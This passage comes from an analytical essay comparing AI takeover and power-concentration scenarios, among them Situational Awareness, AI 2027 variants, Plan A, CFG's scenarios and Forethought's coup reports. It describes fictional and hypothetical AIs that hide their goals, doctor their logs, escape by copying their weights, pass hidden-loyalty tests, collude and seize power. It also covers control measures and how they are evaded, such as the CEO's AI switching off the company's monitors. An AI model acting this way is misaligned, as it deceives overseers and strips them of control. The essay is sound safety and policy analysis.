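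Aschenbrenner's calculation assumes that far more capable models will cost no more per token. His evidence is that GPT-4 cost about as much at its release as GPT-3 had. A company could also run fewer copies faster, perhaps a million at 100 times human speed.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure, since he infers only ten times faster progress from roughly a million times more research effort. He expects so much less mainly because the automated researchers would have to share limited computing power for experiments. Ten times the usual pace would mean a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, or five orders of magnitude, about as large a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland later estimated a higher multiplier, 25, for the same milestone.

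He also considers the objection that new ideas get harder to find, using what he calls napkin math. Algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If that pattern continued, each round of progress would add more automated research effort than the next round required.

In the fastest timeline in "Situational Awareness", AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In a slower one, the last parts of a researcher's job take an extra year or two to automate.

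| Years | Share of AI research done by AI | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Most engineering, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027–28 | More than 90 percent | 3 times or more |
| 2028–29 | All of it | 10 times or more |

Superintelligence then speeds up other fields, beginning with robotics. Aschenbrenner expects the 2030s to bring as much technological change as the whole twentieth century did, including in weapons.

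Aschenbrenner suspects that AI research will be easier to automate than biology, because AI researchers can do their whole job on a computer while biologists need laboratories. The intelligence explosion might therefore start before AI can design extreme new pathogens, and the world would then get no biological "warning shot" beforehand. He does think that a demonstration of AI helping novices make bioweapons could alarm Washington earlier. In his scenario, the worst misuse comes after AI research is automated, whereas *AI 2027* puts the greatest threat from terrorists before the superhuman AI researcher arrives.

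### Superalignment

Companies steered the models of 2024 mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model tries various answers, people rate them, and training reinforces the behaviour that got good ratings. This works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. The raters wouldn't know whether the code contained a security back door, so their ratings could not teach the model to leave back doors out.

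The gap becomes dangerous once companies train models by trial and error on long tasks. If a company trains a model to run a business and make money, the training may reinforce lying, fraud and seeking power, because these can be profitable. The company would like to add constraints such as "don't break the law", but it can penalise only the violations it notices. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner leaves open what would follow. The systems might be harmless by default, commit isolated frauds, or at some point "conspire to cut out the humans". *AI 2027* describes in detail how one model becomes an adversary. Aschenbrenner's claim is weaker and easier to defend, since it requires only that nobody could rule such an outcome out.

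Aschenbrenner believes people could solve this problem if they had time to learn from their failures, but an intelligence explosion would take that time away. Within perhaps a year, companies would move from systems on which RLHF works to systems on which it fails. Failures would go from embarrassing to catastrophic over the same period, so the first serious one anyone noticed might already be a disaster. The systems would also be built with a decade's worth of new algorithms, and he is almost certain they would no longer reason in readable English.

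His plan has two stages. People first align systems that are only somewhat smarter than they are, and those systems then do the research to align their successors. He compares the first stage to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. Supervising a true superintelligence directly would be more like a first-grader supervising that person.

For the first stage, Aschenbrenner relies partly on the fact that checking work is easier than doing it. A scientific paper takes months to write, but an expert can judge it in a few hours. AI assistants can help by pointing a human reviewer to the one suspicious line in a million. Aschenbrenner doubts that this will help once a model has ideas its supervisors cannot follow. At that point, he hopes that a model which learned honesty on easy questions will stay honest on hard ones. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues tested a version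 of this idea by having a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The larger model performed better than its supervisor, but not as well as it was capable of.

He also wants ways to see what a model is thinking. He regards fully understanding a network's inner workings as a moonshot, and expects more from rough lie detectors and from reading the reasoning that models write out. He hopes simple measures could keep the first AGIs' written reasoning readable. By September 2026 that looked less certain. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it alarming that people could not reliably follow what OpenAI's Astra model was thinking.

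In case alignment fails anyway, Aschenbrenner proposes further defences. Companies would cut the data centre off from outside networks, use weaker but trusted models to watch stronger ones, and remove biology and chemistry from the training data. They would also delay training models on the results of long tasks for as long as possible, because he thinks such training is the kind most likely to produce harmful long-term goals. This delay is hard to reconcile with his forecast, in which the automated researcher has to work alone for weeks. He expects that skill to require a new kind of training, perhaps with some trial and error.

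Aschenbrenner's optimism comes from the record of deep learning. Models often generalise as their developers hoped; for example, feedback on English answers also improves their behaviour in French. He also saw many promising ideas that hardly anyone had tried, because only a few dozen researchers were working seriously on the problem. In an earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he noted that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expected the same of alignment. But this approach depends on learning from failures, which researchers might not survive during an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, calling muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", but thinks it may be the only one available.

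### Theft, new weapons and dictatorship

A spy could steal a model's weights or the algorithmic secrets needed to train it. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the secrets were the more urgent problem, because they could soon be worth as much to China as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and someone could pass them on in an hour-long call. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

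Aschenbrenner gives good evidence that security at AI companies was poor. According to American prosecutors, a Google employee stole AI code by pasting it into a notes app and saving the notes as PDFs. Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where, by his reading, level 3 would stop North Korea and level 4 would give a company a chance against the most capable states. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme, a private company would probably lose its model weights if China made stealing them its top priority.

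Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could immediately put millions of copies to work, even if it had been far behind, and the United States would lose its lead.

*Situational Awareness* argues that whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. It compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence might give as great a military advantage. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, if new sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

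At home, a dictator could replace soldiers and police officers, who might mutiny, with obedient machines, and use near-perfect lie detectors to find dissenters. Aschenbrenner fears that such a dictatorship could be permanent, unlike any before it.

Rogue states and terrorists do not need to win the race to superintelligence, because they can steal it from the winner. North Korea has a biological weapons programme, but American officials assess that its ability to genetically engineer organisms is limited. Aschenbrenner suspects that the main constraint is a shortage of top scientists, which a stolen superintelligence would remove. He imagines a pathogen that spreads silently and then kills on command, cheap enough for a terrorist group. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI has almost the same weapon.

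### Which danger he ranks first

Aschenbrenner writes at the start of the alignment chapter that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". In a note, he says he worries most about general chaos around superintelligence, including new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers nobody has foreseen. He adds that authoritarian rulers might use superintelligence to stay in power for billions of years. In the next chapter, he describes new means of mass death as the greatest existential risk from AGI, at least if history is a guide.

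Misalignment is not the dominant danger in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thinks other dangers are bigger, and he doesn't treat an AI takeover as uniquely irreversible, because a dictatorship could also last forever. Misalignment also doesn't determine how his scenario ends, since he stops around 2030 without saying how things turn out. The alignment chapter is the longest of the three on these dangers, at 21 pages, but the chapters on theft and on rivalry with China total 31.

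In his essay, all the dangers grow together once AI can do AI research, so misalignment does not overtake the others. He imagines that the people in charge at the time might tell themselves that their AI misbehaved in a test, but they adjusted the training and the measurements now look fine, though nobody really understands why. They would also note that China has just stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion.

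Aschenbrenner's ranking depends on his optimism about alignment. Permanent dictatorship becomes a serious danger only if someone has learned to make superintelligence obey, because a dictator couldn't rely on a system with its own goals as a police force. A reader who thinks alignment will probably fail could accept everything Aschenbrenner says about China and still rank misalignment first. His fear of new weapons depends less on this optimism, because a system might design a working pathogen for its owner well before it could rebel.

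### One policy for both dangers

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he calls The Project. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also argues for it, partly because he thinks private control would let a chief executive overthrow the government.

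The Project is meant to deal with both theft and misalignment. A data centre with no outside connections is harder for spies to get into and for an AI to get out of. A lead over China also helps with both problems. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, or spend much of its computing power on alignment research, but a two-month lead would allow neither.

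Once America was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. Aschenbrenner regards any earlier treaty as fanciful, because a few months of secret work could give the side that cheated a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner can be read as saying that automating AI research makes both misalignment and state rivalry more dangerous, and that one policy addresses both. Whether it would work is less clear. A lead improves safety only if the people who have it are willing to give some of it up. He complains that no AI company had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and he is not confident that a government would do better. Tight security could also keep out people who might notice a problem. In the hopeful ending of *AI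 2027*, the company catches its misaligned model after bringing in several dozen outside researchers, and strict limits on who may know what would make that harder. Aschenbrenner also expects competition to push superintelligence into the armed forces fairly quickly, where a misaligned system could do the most damage.

In *AI 2027*, the race with China matters mainly because it gives people a reason to ignore misalignment. A Chinese victory is hardly a separate danger, because China's AI is also misaligned and eventually makes a deal with the American one. Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race ruins the chances of careful alignment work, but he thinks losing to an obedient Chinese superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe. He therefore opposes a pause, while the AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

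His recommended policy nevertheless closely resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In both, the government combines the computing power of several companies, spends its lead on safety, and makes a deal from a position of strength. In the race ending, America stays ahead but wastes its lead, and nearly everyone dies.

### Objections to the plan

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before Aschenbrenner's time there and recently joined its board, shares the fear of theft but draws a different conclusion. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. He argued that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal the system in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and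 a company that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down.

Aschenbrenner describes the same trap, but he wants companies to improve security while they keep building. That made more sense in 2024, when he thought there were three or four years left and expected that protecting model weights properly would take years of preparation. If Christiano is right about the timing, a company that starts now cannot finish before it needs the protection.

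Others object to Aschenbrenner's treatment of China. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 conversation, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also considers international coordination necessary, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase. Aschenbrenner would reply that neither country will accept limits while it might still win. He wants a clear American lead for the sake of safety, but one of his own notes suggests that such a lead could provoke an attack. A country that is falling behind has only a short time to disable its rival's data centres before the gap becomes permanent, so he expects it to be very strongly tempted to strike first.

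Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, agrees with Aschenbrenner that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not it goes rogue. But Nielsen thinks that much alignment research increases this danger by speeding up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A good example comes from Aschenbrenner himself, who notes that safety researchers invented RLHF and so made chatbots commercially useful. If the worst outcomes come from people who control obedient systems, successful alignment does not prevent them, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends even more on security and on who is in charge.

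Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) describes him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI, with money from the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, among others. He also writes in the essay that he bet heavily on Nvidia in early 2023. Such investments pay off if AI grows as fast as he predicts, which is a reason to check his growth figures with some care. His financial interest has less bearing on how he ranks the dangers.

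## Other takeover scenarios and where they place the turning point

*Situational Awareness* ends before any AI takes over. Other writers have extended the scenario or tried to work out how governments could prevent a takeover. They disagree more than one might expect about what capabilities an AI needs before its aims determine the outcome.

### U3 and Sable

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published his story in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. The story begins with models that can operate a computer and covers about two years. A company uses self-improvement loops to train a much stronger successor, U3, which soon automates the company's research and development. Some people worry that they cannot follow U3's thinking, but the company mostly ignores them because commercial and geopolitical competition is intense. U3 develops its own aims but keeps acting cooperatively.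 Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's computers. It later provokes a war between the United States and China and releases engineered organisms that kill most people.

The turning point in this scenario is much the same as in *AI 2027*, with automated research first and superintelligence soon after. The AI itself uses the organisms at the end as a weapon, and misuse by outsiders does not drive the plot.

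The main exception is a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It follows Sable, an AI built by the fictional company Galvanic. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in a form that people cannot read, and performs better the more chips it runs on at once. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on famous unsolved math problems. During the run, Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants outside the company's control, and it hides this conclusion.

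Although nobody has asked Sable to do AI research, it becomes dangerous because it can plan, keep a secret and copy itself onto computers that Galvanic does not control. It then raises money and recruits people. It puts off building a smarter successor because it cannot be sure that the successor would share its aims. Instead, it releases a virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer, and people desperate for treatments hand over chips, laboratories and robots to AI to search for them. Sable becomes superintelligent only after that, and humanity dies out.

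Sable is therefore a counterexample on timing. Its aims become decisive before AI has automated AI research, although it still completes the takeover by improving itself. The story depends on a sudden jump in ability, with one night on 200,000 chips taking the place of the months of automated research in *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares would not insist on the details, since they think the ending is much easier to predict than the path to it.

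### Three companies nearly level

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals. By January 2026 the real race looked much closer, and Steven Veld, working with the AI Futures Project, published a variant called *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Its two main changes are that two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld kept the 2027 dates so that readers could see the effect of these changes, though he also assumed slightly easier alignment and a more competent American government. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and consider them at least plausible.

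China again steals Agent-2 early on, but the first deaths come from an accident. The three companies release their models quickly because they need the revenue. A hospital network has NeuroMorph's model update the software that dispenses its drugs, and four patients die after the model removes a safety check to make the system faster. The logs show that the model had identified the risk of an overdose and did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain's share is 3 percent.

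The turning point comes in September 2027, when Agent-4 becomes the first superhuman AI researcher and starts working against OpenBrain. It expects the company may catch it. Copying its own weights out would leave it short of chips and allies, so it keeps that as a last resort. Because it helps run OpenBrain's security, it can let the next Chinese theft succeed. In China, it allies with Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned.

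After someone leaks a memo about Agent-4, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3 model to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's record, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned.

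In *AI 2027* that decision saves humanity, but in this scenario Agent-4 copies itself onto crypto-mining farms and small cloud services, and in November it publishes its own weights. It offers help to the leaders of several dozen countries that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen governments start using it. It also helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs so that frightened governments will give it more power, and works with a few terrorist groups to make viruses.

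At this point misuse is barely distinguishable from misalignment, because the terrorists are misusing an AI while also carrying out its plan. Agent-4 refuses any request that would set back its own goals. Someone who looked only at the attacks would blame the terrorists and the freely available weights, and would miss why the weights were available.

Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, by now called Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and most of that chance depends on turning people against each other. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the United States limits its response and the world war the two AIs need does not happen, so they bargain instead. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Governments initially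 enforce the deal by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Humanity survives and prospers, but with only a quarter of outer space.

Misalignment still determines how this story ends, but people lose most of the universe rather than their lives. They survive mainly because of Elara-3. Elaris had given up some speed to keep its model's reasoning readable, and switched to neuralese only when it could use NeuroMorph's research to check the result. If all three companies had been equally careless, they might have produced three misaligned AIs. Veld also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and says he wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

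### What Plan A guards against

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is about what governments would have to prevent. Thomas Larsen led the work, with co-authors Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 2030 date is Larsen's median estimate. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he expected superintelligence before then if there was no deal.

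In the same interview Kokotajlo gave his own ranking of the dangers the plan is meant to address: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of jobs and, last, terrorists using bioweapons. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises another interview, in which he described misuse by weak actors as mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where attack may be easier than defence. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues.

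From the start, the deal forbids intelligence explosions driven by automated research. AI systems can still help with research, and the two governments set a limit on how capable models may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, the deal pauses progress at top-expert-dominating AI.

Kokotajlo argues for banning the intelligence explosion mainly because it would probably leave too little time for alignment. He estimates that full automation of AI research could lead to superintelligence within a few months to a year. Alignment would probably take longer, because a clever misaligned AI may hide its failures until it is too late, and because developers may have to stop several times and retrain their models differently. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, though a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years.

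The pause comes at top-expert-dominating AI, roughly the point where the planners think people would lose control. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its safety does not depend on these AIs being aligned. They run in data centres with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do. The models' reasoning stays readable because nobody is racing to make it more efficient. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

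A top-expert-dominating AI is roughly as good at AI research as Agent-4 is in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the crossover comes within weeks of AI reaching this level, while in Plan A, AI remains at this level for years and people stay in charge. If Plan A is right, the crossover depends both on what the AI can do and on how fast research runs compared with how fast people can check it. Slower and more open research would then move the crossover from the superhuman AI researcher to somewhere near superintelligence.

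The scenario cannot prove this, because its authors deliberately had the American government make good decisions. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happens.

If the deal broke down, the crossover could also return in a more dangerous form, because the world would have kept making chips during the slowdown. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster. A hundred times as much would make it about ten times faster, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could be over in five weeks. Plan A therefore puts new data centres where the rival can destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

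Plan A also gives up much of the secrecy that makes misuse a minor concern in *AI 2027*. Companies would publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios, and companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders. Terrorists and hostile governments could read the research too, so the plan relies on monitoring to stop them from using it. Inspectors would watch the data centres, and AI-driven industry would stay inside special zones, so that nobody could secretly turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a bioweapon. According to Alexander, the team estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the pause cannot last forever.

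### If automated research does not take off

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI*, by Bengüsu Özcan, Daan Juijn, Jakob Graabak and Sam Bogerd. Each starts in mid-2025 and has two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research produces rapid progress and in whether one actor or several control advanced AI.

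| Scenario | AI's part in AI research | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Limited, and progress stalls for lack of data | AI becomes an ordinary tool | Criminals exploit open-weight models |
| Big AI | Speeds up engineering but has no good research ideas | AI agents raise productivity | American companies try to coerce Europe |
| Diplomacy | Automates a growing share | Researchers solve alignment, and a treaty licenses companies | A pause on releases gives way to rivalry |
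| Arms race | Writes most of the software | The United States and China go to war | Three blocs settle into a tense standoff |
| Take-off | Does nearly all of it by mid-2028 | AI runs the world, broadly for people's benefit | Misaligned AIs take over |

Misaligned AI decides only one of the ten endings outright, in the scenario where research is most fully automated. In the scenarios where progress stays slow, people cause the worst outcomes. In Plateau, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and hackers use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. In Big AI, two of the five dominant American companies suspend their European operations. The other three threaten to leave, and Europe depends on them so heavily that their departure could cripple its economy.

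Misalignment also occurs in these slower scenarios, but it does limited damage. In Plateau, the models learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, so the product is disappointing and investors lose interest.

In a more serious case from Diplomacy, a model called Nova hides several back doors in its company's systems while helping engineers improve security. Months later, a customer tells it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its own back doors, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before researchers recognise its writing style and the company shuts down the servers. Like Sable, Nova escapes before AI has fully automated research, but Nova is not clever enough to stay hidden. The public scare makes governments take alignment more seriously.

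Even so, the 2029 agreement between the United States and China mainly targets misuse. It bans the public release of more capable models, to keep them from terrorists, but lets companies keep developing them internally. EthosAI, the most cautious American company, had asked for a pause that also covered internal models, because people could lose control during training. In one ending, the agreement also keeps outside scientists from studying the newest models, and alignment research falls behind. By contrast, Plan A restricts internal research and opens it to inspection.

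Arms race describes how a conflict between states could start before anyone learns whether a superhuman AI would obey its makers. By 2028 China expects the United States to have superhuman AI within a year and fears a permanent military disadvantage, so it moves against Taiwan. In one ending this leads to a war in which each side bombs the other's data centres. Progress towards automated research makes the war more likely.

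In Take-off, AI automates nearly all research by the summer of 2028, and misuse then gets worse. A Chinese company publishes the weights of superintelligent models. In 2029 terrorists use one of these models, with its safeguards removed, to operate a biological design tool, and they find a laboratory that makes DNA without checking orders. They release their virus at an international airport. Intelligence agencies, which have their own superintelligent systems, detect the signs in time, and cancelled flights and a lockdown stop the outbreak after a few deaths.

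Both endings of Take-off follow from the same history. By 2030 managers approve nearly everything their AI systems recommend, because the systems are almost always right. In the good ending, the AIs go on acting broadly in people's interest. In the bad one, most of them have been waiting to take over. In 2032 small drones assassinate dozens of leaders, and the AIs soon replace themselves with a single successor called Descendent. It confines people to comfortable enclaves, where their numbers fall to 220 million by 2196. The endings differ because the AIs have different goals, and nobody in 2030 can tell which goals their AIs have.

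The scenarios therefore support a conditional version of the crossover. Misalignment decides the outcome only after research has taken off, and even then a war could come first or the AIs could turn out well. CFG chose its scenarios partly for their variety, so the count of one ending in ten is not a probability. The scenarios are also not fully independent of *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on them and CFG was in touch with that project while preparing them.

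### Milestones, rivals and routes to power

| Scenario | When the AI's aims become decisive | Leading AIs | Route to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3 | After it automates its company's research | One | Secretly takes over its makers' computers |
| Sable | Before automated AI research | One | Escapes |
| Superhuman AIs compete | At the superhuman AI researcher | Several | Escapes, then governments take it in |
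| Plan A | Somewhere above top-expert-dominating AI, if the controls work | Many | People hand over some power once they trust it |
| CFG's Take-off, bad ending | After automated research, once AI runs the economy | Many | People hand over power |

Much of the disagreement about the milestone concerns how well an AI could survive after escaping human control. Nova is caught after some petty crime. Agent-4 is a superhuman researcher sheltered by governments, yet it gives itself only a 10 percent chance of winning. Sable wins from a weaker starting position, partly because it stays hidden for so long. A reader who finds Sable's success implausible has a reason to place the turning point later, when an AI controls more of the research and the computers.

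Having more rival AIs does not reliably protect people in these stories, because misaligned AIs with different goals make deals with each other. Agent-4 does this with Deep-1, and the AIs in Take-off do it before they build Descendent. A rival helps if it is aligned and strong enough to bargain for people, as Elara-3 is. Several of the scenarios end with AIs jointly building a successor to enforce their deal, but this is weak evidence that real AIs would do so. Veld took the idea from *AI 2027* and says he does not know whether he returned to it for a good reason or for lack of imagination.

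How the AI gains power makes the most difference to what a company should do. If the AI has to escape, the security that protects its weights from theft also helps to contain it, and companies already have reasons to pay for that security. Such security does little if people willingly give the AI power. They then need to know whether the AI is aligned before they depend on it, and in the bad ending of Take-off, most AI safety researchers are confident that the AI is aligned.

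## Scenarios in which automated research lets a few people seize power

In several of the takeover scenarios, people put AI systems in charge of companies, governments and armies, and the systems turn out to have goals of their own. If the systems obeyed one person instead, the same handover would give that person power over everyone else. The fullest case that this could happen is *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy.

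Aschenbrenner feared that obedient machines would free a dictator from relying on soldiers who might mutiny. The three authors make the same point about civil servants and the staff of AI companies. A chief executive who wanted to tamper with a model for his own benefit would need engineers to do it, and one of them might tell the press. Once AIs do the engineers' work, he no longer needs their cooperation. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with enough AI workers could attempt something as large without persuading anyone that it was right.

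The milestones are therefore the same ones that make misalignment dangerous, the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher.

Companies have already partly automated AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions. Pistillo and colleagues worry about misaligned agents, but so little human review would also help an insider who controlled the agents.

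### The chief executive's quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a story written for the AI Futures Project, depicts this danger. It uses the same dates as *AI 2027* and the same leading company, OpenBrain. It assumes that developers learn in time to give AIs the goals they choose, but that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. It also assumes that one company is well ahead and that its chief executive wants power. Kastner considers it one of a few plausible stories that seem about equally likely.

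By July 2027 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI coders. Its chief executive expects superintelligence soon, and he expects the government to panic and push him aside. He wants a good future for humanity, but he wants to be in charge of it, and he wonders whether OpenBrain's models could be made secretly loyal to him. He doesn't know how to arrange this and is afraid to ask his engineers, since it might be treason. Instead he asks a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. Agent-3 tells him that the main obstacle is the company's automated monitoring, which OpenBrain set up mostly to catch spies and hackers.

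In August, as calls for government oversight grow, he tells Agent-3 to go ahead and puts off deciding whether to ever use the result. He tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating insider threats, and they give him the access he still lacks. His story sounds reasonable because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. Copies of Agent-3 then complete the work with the monitors off. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow the company's Spec but actually serves him.

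The government steps in later that year, but too late. The President sets up an Oversight Committee, and the chief executive loses his special access. A few committee members consider taking more power for themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also builds Agent-5 to be loyal to the chief executive.

In early 2028, Agent-5 helps persuade the government to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, which are three to six months behind. The rivals' chief executives suspect that Agent-5 has a hidden loyalty and get permission to test it with their own AIs. Agent-5 knows what tests to expect and passes them. Officials attribute the rivals' remaining complaints to envy, which is part of the motive.

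Agent-5 then spreads through the economy and the government. It writes speeches for all ambitious people, but it does better work for the chief executive and his allies, and it nudges social media in his favour. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election. The armed forces are reluctant to rely on Agent-5 directly, so they ask it to design simpler AIs for their weapons, and it leaves hidden flaws in those AIs. The chief executive could now stage a coup, but he doesn't need to, because he can replace the President's advisers with his own people and control the government through them. He does so, and most people enjoy peace and prosperity, though Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could also bring a harsher police state or genocide.

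In Kastner's scenario, the decisive act takes place in August 2027, a month before Agent-4 starts plotting in *AI 2027*. The AI only has to be capable of running most of the company's software research, but a few employees must also grant access without asking questions, so automation has not quite removed the human check. Kastner notes that a more mature company would have limited the chief executive's permissions and required several people to approve such access.

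### Presidents, generals and the order of events

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that heads of state and military officials could also use AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They might be able to do it openly. A president could insist that military robots put his orders above the law, and the armed forces could rush to accept such robots for fear of a foreign rival. Strikes would lose their force once AIs could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him win.

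If people would resist AIs that were openly loyal to one person, the AIs could be made secretly loyal instead, and each generation could design the next to serve the same person. Exclusive access to the strongest models makes this easier, because outsiders lack AIs good enough to notice. That access would also let a small group design weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle. The group might need to control only a small part of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

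The three authors combine these elements in a short story. In 2030 the American government merges AI development into one project, much like the one Aschenbrenner expects, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him, and has them make all later systems secretly loyal to him. The military adopts drones and tanks that run on those systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

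Another Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argues that a human takeover would seem to become possible sooner, and with less capable AI, than an AI takeover. AIs can surely take over more easily if they are helping people who want power and already have a good deal of it. This counts against preparing only for the alignment problem and leaving the others for an aligned superintelligence to solve. If a few people have already seized power, they will control the superintelligence, and nobody else will be able to use it to restore the balance.

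Some protections also become harder to get over time. While nobody knows who will win, everyone has a reason to promise to share power, because a guaranteed 20 percent of it is worth more than a 20 percent chance of all of it. The winner no longer has that reason once the outcome is clear. AI researchers could jointly refuse to work for a company that crosses certain lines, but they lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

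The argument about timing is persuasive on when a human takeover becomes possible, but it is little help in estimating how many of the people in a position to attempt one would want to.

### Aligned to whom?

Kastner's Agent-4 fits the definitions of both misuse and misalignment, depending on who counts as the developer. It does what the chief executive wants, so it is aligned to him, and he is misusing it against everyone else. But the safety team meant it to follow the Spec, so from the team's point of view it is adversarially misaligned. Misuse is the better label, because a person chose the goal and benefits from it.

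The distinction affects which research would help. A perfect method for giving an AI whatever goal its maker chooses would prevent the disaster in *AI 2027*, but it would strengthen the chief executive's hold on power in Kastner's scenario.

Someone has to decide what the AI should do when the people in charge of it give a bad order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an AI instructed to obey both the American Constitution and the President. Such an AI needs a rule for how sure it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. An AI that declined to help with extreme power-seeking, even when it was legal, would restore some of the protection that reluctant employees provide now. But the people who control the AI's training could undermine such a rule. Kastner points out that a chief executive might not even need to do this in secret. The Spec could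 leave unclear whom the model ultimately obeys, and the employees who noticed might be loyal to him or feel powerless to object.

Readers of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how obedient AIs should be. One proposed that companies never build a model that obeys every request, such as the one the chief executive consults in Kastner's scenario. Another worried that if AIs were given firm values and those values turned out to be bad, nobody could correct them. An AI that always accepts correction is safer if its developers make mistakes, but it is also more useful to someone trying to seize power.

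### Which outcome is likelier, and which is worse

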